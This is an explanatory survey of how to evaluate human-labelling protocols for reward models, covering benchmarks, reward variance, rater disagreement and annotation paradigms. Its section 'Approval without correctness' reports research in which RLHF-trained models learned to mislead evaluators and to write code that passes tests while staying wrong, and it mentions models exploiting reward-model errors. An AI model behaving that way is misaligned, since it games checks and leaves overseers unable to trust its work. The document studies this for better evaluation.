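| With raw labelling | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| With added task information | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| With the full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The 3.2-point gain is relative to a model trained without new labels. The full protocol gained 2.8 points over raw labelling, of which 0.7 came with the task information and 2.1 with the tools and rules.

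The same annotators worked under all three protocols, so the researchers gave them different pairs each time to prevent them from remembering earlier answers. The three sets had a similar mix of tasks, objective and subjective questions, and controversial and uncontroversial questions. Before the experiment, the researchers also trained a reward model on each set, and the models' scores differed by at most 0.6 points.

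That check gives a rough idea of how much scores vary when the protocol stays the same. The 2.8-point gain is well above 0.6, so the full protocol probably produced better training data. The 0.7-point gain from task information could easily be due to chance in which pairs went into which set. Liu and colleagues report one score per protocol, with no repeated seeds, which makes small differences even harder to interpret.

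The reason the full protocol did better is less clear, because it combined search, language models and detailed rules, and the experiment can't separate their effects. For many objective questions, language models judged each response correct or incorrect before the annotator made a choice, so some of the gain may have come from annotators accepting good suggestions rather than judging better themselves. If the annotators used the three protocols in order of complexity, they also had the most practice when they used the full one.

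The protocols may also have changed which pairs entered the training data. Annotators discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which response was better, and someone with a search engine will discard different pairs from someone without one. The rest of the pipeline stayed the same, so the human labels probably served as examples for language models that labelled further pairs. In that case, a better human label could have improved several machine labels.

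The test sets were mostly, but perhaps not completely, independent of the protocols. One of the project's benchmarks, RMB, uses preferences based on GPT-4's ratings, which people then checked. Annotators under the full protocol could consult GPT-4o, a later model from the same company. If the two models rate responses similarly, the full protocol had a small advantage on that benchmark.

The paper doesn't report agreement between annotators, so we don't know whether agreement would have favoured the same protocol. It does report how often several methods matched the project's own reference labels. On objective questions, people without language models matched 81% of them, language models alone matched 75%, and the full combination of people and language models matched 93%. But people who could use language models produced the reference labels, so, as with held-out labels, a method that resembles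 that process has an advantage.

Annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of \$0.10 to \$0.70. Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million unchecked pairs gave no improvement over the seed model, so in that case more labels did not make up for the lack of checking. Language models had labelled most of those pairs, however, so the result doesn't settle whether a team with a fixed budget would do better to buy a large number of raw human labels instead.

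### Test sets that resist superficial cues

An average score can't show whether a new protocol made the reward model less dependent on length or formatting. The team needs a test set in which those features often favor the wrong answer, like the adversarial pairs in LLMBar.

RM-Bench, a test set from 2024, uses pairs of responses that differ only slightly in content, sometimes by a single word that introduces a factual error. It then varies their style. In the easy version the correct response is presented more impressively, in the normal version the styles match, and in the hard version the wrong response is presented more impressively. Liu and colleagues report these scores, in per cent.

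| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The first model does worse than chance on the hard pairs. If the accuracy gap between easy and hard pairs measures reliance on the cue, as in the shared-cue model, style determines about 47% of the first model's choices, 38% of the second's and 11% of the third's. A team could calculate this gap for reward models trained under its old and new protocols. The Skywork experiment gives only an average for each protocol, so it doesn't show how much of the 2.8-point gain came from relying less on style.

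JudgeBench takes its response pairs from difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and labels them by correctness instead of preference. Several reward models that scored above 90% on RewardBench scored only 60% to 70% on JudgeBench, where guessing would give 50%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives one correct response and three wrong ones for most of its 1,865 prompts, which makes guessing less useful. About 70% of the prompts came from real conversations with chatbots and had not appeared in other public tests. Some prompts add an instruction that a program can check, such as answering without the letter "u". Others have several correct answers. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than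 any gap among the correct ones. Reward models score about 20 points lower on this test than on the original RewardBench.

A carefully built test set can still contain labelling errors. To label factual accuracy, Malik and colleagues asked two language models to judge each response separately and kept the response only if the models agreed. The team spot-checked the results, but a response could still be labelled accurate if both models missed the same error.

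A quick way to check a test set for length bias is to score it with a program that ranks responses only by length. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes such a verbosity baseline. On the paper's comparisons with verifiable answers, the baseline averaged 46% and got 31% of the programming pairs right, so a reward model can't do well on these comparisons by favouring long responses. If a length-only program scored 70% on a team's test set, the team should be suspicious of high scores from its reward models.

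Results for separate skills are more useful than a single average. Malik and colleagues trained the same base model on two public preference datasets. With the first, it scored 74.3 on factual accuracy and 71.3 on recognising whether a response stays on topic. With the second, it scored 62.9 and 93.7. The second dataset gave the higher average across all skills, 66.7 against 63.5, but a team building a medical assistant might well prefer the first. The datasets differed in their prompts as well as their labels, so this isn't a comparison of protocols, but a protocol change could produce the same kind of trade-off.

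### From the reward model to the language model

Downstream accuracy is itself a proxy for what developers want, a better language model. How well it serves as a proxy depends partly on how they use the reward model.

The simplest use is best-of-N sampling. A language model writes, say, 16 responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one to show. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way on tasks including mathematics, programming and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's score on *RewardBench 2* and the quality of the responses it picked was 0.87. *ToolRM* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.84 for reward models that judge how language models call software tools. Best-of-N sampling is therefore a useful next step for a team comparing protocols, and it takes fairly little compute. The team can use each reward model to choose among the same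 responses to problems with known answers, then count the correct choices.

A reward model that chooses well among a few responses may not choose well among many. More responses increase the chance that one is correct, but also the chance that one has a flaw that raises its score. When Frick and colleagues increased the number of responses to programming problems towards 32, many reward models eventually started choosing worse ones.

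The link is weaker when the reward model helps train the language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to raise those scores. Malik and colleagues did this with 17 reward models and the same starting language model. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced worse language models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. A new protocol that raises the reward model's accuracy by two or three points might therefore make no visible difference to the language model trained with it.

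Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the language model they were used to train, or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient. Comparing protocols can avoid much of this problem, because both reward models can share a suitable base model and the same prompts.

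#### Why accuracy isn't enough

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which response it scores higher, but training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose three responses should rank first, second and third. One reward model scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, and another scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Both are perfectly accurate, but the first provides almost no signal for training the language model.

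Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, made this precise using reward variance, which measures the spread of the scores that a reward model $r$ gives to responses the language model is likely to write. For two such responses $y$ and $y'$ to a prompt $x$, drawn independently, it equals half the average squared gap:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

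The training time needed to raise the average quality of responses by a given amount is provably at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the reward variance averaged over prompts. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum training time is ten times longer, however accurate the reward model is.

They also tested the idea experimentally, using an existing reward model in place of human preferences to define the right answers. They squeezed its scores together without changing their order, which produced a reward model with 100% accuracy and a variance of 0.11. Five ordinary reward models had accuracies of 59% to 66% on the language model's own responses, but variances of 0.31 to 0.63. Less accurate models improved the language model considerably faster than the perfectly accurate one.

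After one pass through the training data, improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. An average of variance and a broader measure of accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The study used only a handful of reward models, and the researchers had built one of them to be accurate and ineffective, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about ordinary reward models. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, because the language model can start to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and real quality can then fall while the scores keep rising.

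A team comparing two protocols can record the spread of each reward model's scores as well as its accuracy, using responses from the language model the team plans to train. The team should first put both reward models on the same scale, because doubling every score quadruples the variance without widening the gap between good and bad responses relative to the model's usual range of scores.

#### Mixed results from full training runs

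Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to choose preferred and rejected responses to 8,000 prompts, then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of choices. They released the nine resulting models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, and collected 12,190 votes. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original Llama model, although the differences were within the margin of error.

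Their best benchmark measure correlated at 0.77 with the final ratings. With nine models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, and the researchers picked this measure after comparing many. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the final ratings.

The most predictive measures came from earlier Chatbot Arena votes, and the final ratings were also based on Chatbot Arena votes. If voters like a certain style, a reward model that favours the same style will do well on both. When the researchers adjusted the final ratings for style, the correlations with earlier votes fell slightly, while those for tests with verifiable answers did not change. So this shared preference explains some of the relationship, but apparently not most of it. The researchers also found that a reward model's weaker categories predicted the final ratings better than its average did, perhaps because a language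 model can exploit any area where the reward model is inaccurate.

Later studies have reached different conclusions about how well accuracy predicts the outcome of training, in part because they compare different ranges of reward models. *R-Align* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.37 between accuracy on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data and the quality of the trained language models. But all the reward models were between 73% and 76% accurate, and such small differences can't predict much. A measure that also checked whether the reward models gave sound reasons for their choices had a correlation of 0.95.

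Liu and colleagues compared four reward models that were further apart, with average benchmark scores from 69.1 to 85.8, and used each to train two different language models. For both language models, a better reward model always produced a better result. Training with the weakest reward model lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 33.2 to 31.6, while training with the strongest raised it to 40.9. Four reward models are too few to establish a general rule, but here large differences in reward model accuracy did carry over to the language models.

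How well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of training with it also depends on the test set. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained language models with 17 reward models and compared the results with the reward models' accuracy on two benchmarks. Accuracy on one benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on the other, which the researchers had designed themselves, explained more than 60%. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gave more weight to ranking errors that should do more harm in training. This usually improved the prediction, though the correlation could still be weak.

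A team that can train language models under both protocols should check what raises the models' scores. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that training with a small reward model tended to raise scores by making responses longer, while a larger reward model kept their length much more stable. A protocol whose raters favour length could have a similar effect, although the labels were not the cause in that study.

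### Approval without correctness

Human judgments of the final language model may not show whether the labelling protocol has improved. If the judges have the same weaknesses as the raters who supplied the labels, training can teach the model to exploit those weaknesses.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared people's judgments with reference answers before and after a model was trained on human feedback. Training made people more likely to approve the model's answers without making them more correct. On programming tasks, the model learned to write programs that passed every test the evaluators had designed but were still partly wrong. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors people usually look for. The researchers used ordinary training methods and did not set out to train a deceptive model.

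In an invented example, a model answers half of its questions correctly, and evaluators approve 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 55%. After training, it still answers half correctly, but its explanations are more convincing. Evaluators now approve 85% of the correct answers and 55% of the wrong ones. The approval rate has risen to 70%, while the evaluators' accuracy has dropped from 75% to 65%.

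A team that compared protocols by approval would count this as a 15-point improvement. To avoid that, the team can ask the language models trained under each protocol the same questions with verifiable answers, then report how many answers are right and how many of the wrong ones people approve.

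## Judgments with no single correct answer

Questions with verifiable answers can be used to test whether a protocol helps raters find the truth. But raters also judge whether a joke is funny, whether a condolence message is too formal, or whether a chatbot should have taken sides on abortion. Reasonable people differ on these questions, which changes what each metric measures.

Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users would prefer condolence message A after reading both carefully, and 40% would prefer B. If the raters are a random sample of these users and answer honestly, the probability that two of them agree is 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. This accurately reflects the division among users, although agreement that low would normally alarm a team. A protocol that pushed the labels to 90% for A would raise agreement to 82% but record users' preferences less accurately.

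Scoring raters against a gold set that names A as correct would mark four in ten honest raters as wrong. Downstream accuracy is also limited, because even a reward model that predicted the split in users' views exactly could match only 60% of their individual choices on this pair. Planted errors can still be used to check raters, but only on the parts of a message that can be wrong, such as the date of the funeral.

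### Why raters disagree

A team can't tell from low agreement alone whether it has a problem. Harvey and colleagues distinguish several problems that look alike in the data but need different remedies. The examples here are invented.

| Source of disagreement | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A tired rater skips the fact check that the guidelines require and approves a wrong date. | Feedback, retraining or a different rater |
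| Unclear instructions | Asked for the more "helpful" reply to someone who has lost a job, one rater picks the most informative reply and another the most comforting. | Better guidelines |
| Insufficient information | Raters must decide whether "see you in court" is a threat, without knowing whether the sender is a lawyer or a tennis partner. | More context, or dropping the item |
| Real difference of opinion | Two raters read the same joke about a funeral with care, and only one finds it funny. | Recording both views, or a rule about which to apply |

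Repeat questions can help identify careless raters, and an option to mark an item as impossible to judge can reveal missing information. Harvey and colleagues also suggest using repeat questions to distinguish unclear instructions from differences of opinion, but this is less reliable because raters can misread an instruction the same way each time. Asking raters to explain a few of their choices is probably a better test.

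Treating every disagreement as carelessness can be unfair, and replacing the annotators won't help if the instructions are vague. According to Harvey and colleagues, annotation managers often treat disagreement this way, and some have rejected the work of large numbers of annotators and refused to pay for it.

### Strict guidelines for hate speech

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) showed in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* how much a protocol can raise agreement on a contested question. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

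| Question | Guidance | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None beyond a short prompt | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The first group's 73.9% agreement is only about 7 percentage points above chance. Together with a kappa of 0.20, it implies chance agreement of about 67%, which is high because roughly four fifths of the labels fell in one category.

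The third group's results show that the new wording did little by itself and that the detailed guidelines made the difference. Members of this group tended to disagree about the same posts as the first group, which suggests that people with only a short definition fell back on their own views.

The new protocol replaced the question with one that has a more definite answer, so the second group's answers can't be called better than the first's. The first group reported what they personally found hateful, while the second reported whether posts met a definition that someone else had written. A person can find a post hateful and correctly say that it doesn't meet the definition.

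Whether that is progress depends on what the labels are for. A researcher who wants to know how many people find a post hateful would want the first set. A social media company enforcing its content policy would want the second, provided the raters applied the guidelines correctly, which the agreement figure can't confirm.

### Preference data on which raters divide

Raters asked to pick the better response are rarely told whose idea of "better" to use. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the results in the individual ratings behind two public datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, three to five people scored the responses in each of about 12,000 pairs. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with high disagreement, but the researchers obtained them for the study.

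Raters preferred different responses in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. These figures probably exaggerate how many pairs are really contested, because even if nine in ten people prefer the same response, a panel of four will include at least one dissenter 34% of the time. A stricter count, which includes only pairs where each response had at least one rater who thought it significantly better, gives 11% for MultiPref and 15% for HelpSteer2.

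For each dataset, three of the researchers examined 50 pairs that raters had disagreed about and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
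| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |

In one pair of responses, the user had asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response covered several factors in 356 words, while the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Either could suit a reasonable user. Raters as a group often favour longer responses, but individuals frequently disagree about how long a response should be.

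Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotator error. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that there was usually a plausible reason to disagree. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the responses, but a difference in length between two responses doesn't prove that the raters disagreed because of length. The researchers' own agreement about the causes was moderate, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

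They also tested whether reward models can detect when raters disagree. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives each response one score, so a small gap between two scores could mean that everyone finds the responses about equal or that half the raters strongly prefer each one. They compared this with a model that predicts both an average score and how much raters' opinions vary around it.

On MultiPref, the standard reward model and the alternative predicted individual raters' choices about equally well, with accuracies of 66.3% and 66.4%. But the alternative was better at identifying pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. It scored 0.615 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1, while the standard model scored 0.458. A team that looked only at downstream accuracy would have missed this difference. Training the standard model on every individual label instead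 of the majority label didn't help (0.438), so a protocol that preserves disagreement may bring no benefit unless the team also changes the reward model.

Automated judges had a similar weakness. A language model comparing responses declared a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that divided raters and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it declared a winner somewhat less often for divided pairs (57.3%) than for agreed ones (64.6%). Declaring a winner isn't always wrong, since a divided pair can have a clear majority, but it hides the minority view. It can also penalise a model for following a reasonable policy. When raters were divided over whether a model should have refused a request, the judge chose the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

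### When one label isn't enough

Sometimes a single rater can see a case for two labels. For example, a rater may find a comment toxic under one reading of the instructions but not under another. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy and study how it affects teams that choose an automated judge by comparing its labels with people's.

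Most such comparisons use forced choice, where each rater must select one label. The alternative is a response set, which contains every label the rater thinks could reasonably apply. Forced choices lose information, because an even split between "toxic" and "not toxic" may mean that half the raters are sure of each answer, or that all of them find both answers reasonable and pick one at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices alone unless the task tells raters what to do when several labels fit, such as choosing "maybe".

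People and language models may resolve borderline cases differently. Suppose people consider 20 of 100 comments clearly toxic, 50 clearly harmless and 30 borderline, and label the borderline ones harmless when they must choose between toxic and harmless. One automated judge identifies all three groups correctly but labels borderline comments toxic when forced to choose. A second labels borderline comments as people do but misses 15 of the 20 clearly toxic ones.

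Under forced choice, the first judge matches people on 70 comments and the second on 85, so a team would pick the second, even though it misses most of the toxic comments. With response sets, the first judge would match people on all 100 and the second on 85 at most. The team could then decide what to do with borderline comments, perhaps removing them from a children's site and leaving them up elsewhere.

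In tests with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that validation by forced choice could select a judge that performed, in the worst case, 31% worse than the one their method selected. In an example about toxic comments from an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight models, Mistral Small ranked first when the researchers compared response sets but second to last under forced choice.

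Experts also disagree when they give each item a single label. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) had five procurement experts assign each of 389 sentences from business-to-business sales documents to one of four categories: performance and efficiency, user experience and brand, obligation and safety, or no persuasive value. Although the experts had agreed on the definitions beforehand, their Fleiss' kappa was only about 0.28.

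Carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason the experts disagreed. When they saw a sentence a second time, they gave it the same label 71% to 90% of the time, depending on the expert. These percentages aren't directly comparable with kappa, but they suggest fairly settled judgments. The sample included difficult sentences on purpose, so agreement on ordinary ones might be higher.

One sentence described software that would automate data processing and free staff for strategic work. A reader could label this as efficiency, as user experience because staff would enjoy their jobs more, or as safety because automation reduces human error. The experts may have agreed on all the benefits and still chosen different labels, since they had no guidance on which benefit should take priority.

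Rair and colleagues looked for such overlaps by having five language models answer nine yes-or-no questions about each of 4,699 sentences. Of the sentences that fit at least one persuasive category, 44.6% fit two or more. This count is generous because a single "yes" from one model was enough to place a sentence in a category. But the models' answers overlapped most between efficiency and user experience, the same two categories the experts most often disagreed over.

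The questions also exposed unclear instructions. The models often disagreed about whether a sentence described a "mandatory requirement", and the researchers point out that the definition didn't specify whether this meant legally, contractually or operationally required. A better definition could fix that. For sentences with several real benefits, the team could let raters choose more than one label or add a rule for breaking ties. The rule would probably raise kappa, but it would do so by changing what raters are asked, as the hate speech guidelines did.

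### Whether a protocol should settle disagreements

Some researchers and developers want a protocol to define what it measures precisely enough for trained raters to agree. A deployed model has to respond somehow when a user asks for a risky joke, and a company may want it to respond the same way every time. Written guidelines also let outsiders read and criticise the chosen standard. Röttger and colleagues add that disagreement is useful under this approach because it points to a rater who has misapplied the guidelines or to a gap in them.

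The main objection to setting a single standard is that someone has to choose it. Two careful teams can choose differently, as happened when pairs of researchers wrote guidelines for chatbot replies, and the people a policy affects most may have no say. Guidelines also never cover everything, however long they are. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of them in 2021, and even detailed legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation.

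Some researchers want the labels to preserve the distribution of views. A majority vote can discard the views of a minority whose opinion matters, such as the people a slur targets. Keeping every label also shows where opinion varies. Röttger and colleagues cite research in eight countries that found large differences in how harmful people considered sexually explicit language, but general agreement that support for mass murder was very harmful.

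This approach is expensive because it needs many raters per item. With five raters, the 95% margin of error on a 60–40 split is about 43 percentage points, and reducing it to 10 takes nearly 100 raters. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. Sincere minority views are also hard to separate from mistakes, and a company still has to decide how its model should behave.

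Röttger and colleagues don't consider either approach better in general, but they urge teams to choose one before collecting labels. That seems right, because the choice determines what counts as improvement.

Both sides should count better accuracy on the factual parts of a task as an improvement. Raters may differ about the tone of a medical answer, but a protocol that helps them notice a wrong dose is still better. Both sides also have reason to want each rater to answer consistently over time, since a rater who changes sides every week is neither following a standard nor expressing a settled opinion. Consistency is only a minimum requirement, because raters who rely on a shortcut can be consistent too.

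A team with a fixed standard should also check whether raters apply it correctly to new items, by comparing their labels with reference labels from the people responsible for the standard. A second group of raters, trained only on the written guidelines, should reach the same labels. In this case, higher agreement is useful supporting evidence that the protocol has improved.

A team that wants its labels to represent its users should compare them with a larger, properly sampled survey of those users on some of the same items. If 60% of users prefer A, a protocol in which 63% of labels favour A is better than one in which 90% do, even if its annotators agree less often. The team can also test whether the labels predict later choices, such as which of two draft emails a person actually sends. This test is less relevant when the labels are meant to apply a fixed standard, because a safety policy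 may deliberately forbid what users would choose.

### Shared cues in matters of opinion

A superficial cue can do harm even when there is no correct answer, because a label based on it can differ from what the rater would think after reading both responses.

Suppose users who read carefully are evenly split over which of two condolence messages is kinder. Half the raters read carefully, and the other half skim and pick the longer message. The longer message then gets 50% + 25% = 75% of the votes, and the chance that two raters agree is 62.5%, compared with 50% if all the raters had read carefully. No single vote is provably wrong, but the team would conclude that users favour the longer message by three to one.

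Length is harder to deal with than in factual questions, because some people prefer a longer message. To tell whether raters prefer the longer message or are just skimming, a team could randomly choose some of them to answer a question about the content of each message before they vote. If the longer message loses much of its lead in that group, skimming probably caused the lead. If the lead remains, users may like longer messages. Later choices can also help, but only if people read properly when they make them.

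Even attentive raters may not have a settled opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of research showing that people often form a preference only when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. In one dataset they examined, a chatbot gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and the same person scored it 87 out of 100 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater was thinking about.

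A person who chooses A in 75% of situations arguably has a weak preference for A, which a model can learn. Ghafouri and colleagues accept such variation as harmless when it comes from weighing relevant considerations differently. They object when it comes from the wording of the question or the order of the responses, because a model shouldn't learn to imitate those effects.

Labels from a representative sample of annotators can still reflect a bias that the population shares. Röttger and colleagues cite studies in which annotators who were not Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A representative sample could reproduce that pattern, and a model trained on the labels would learn to penalise the dialect. One of those studies found that targeted prompts to annotators reduced the racial bias but did not eliminate it. If such a prompt changes annotators' answers,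 their first answers may have reflected the dialect more than a considered view of what the writer said.
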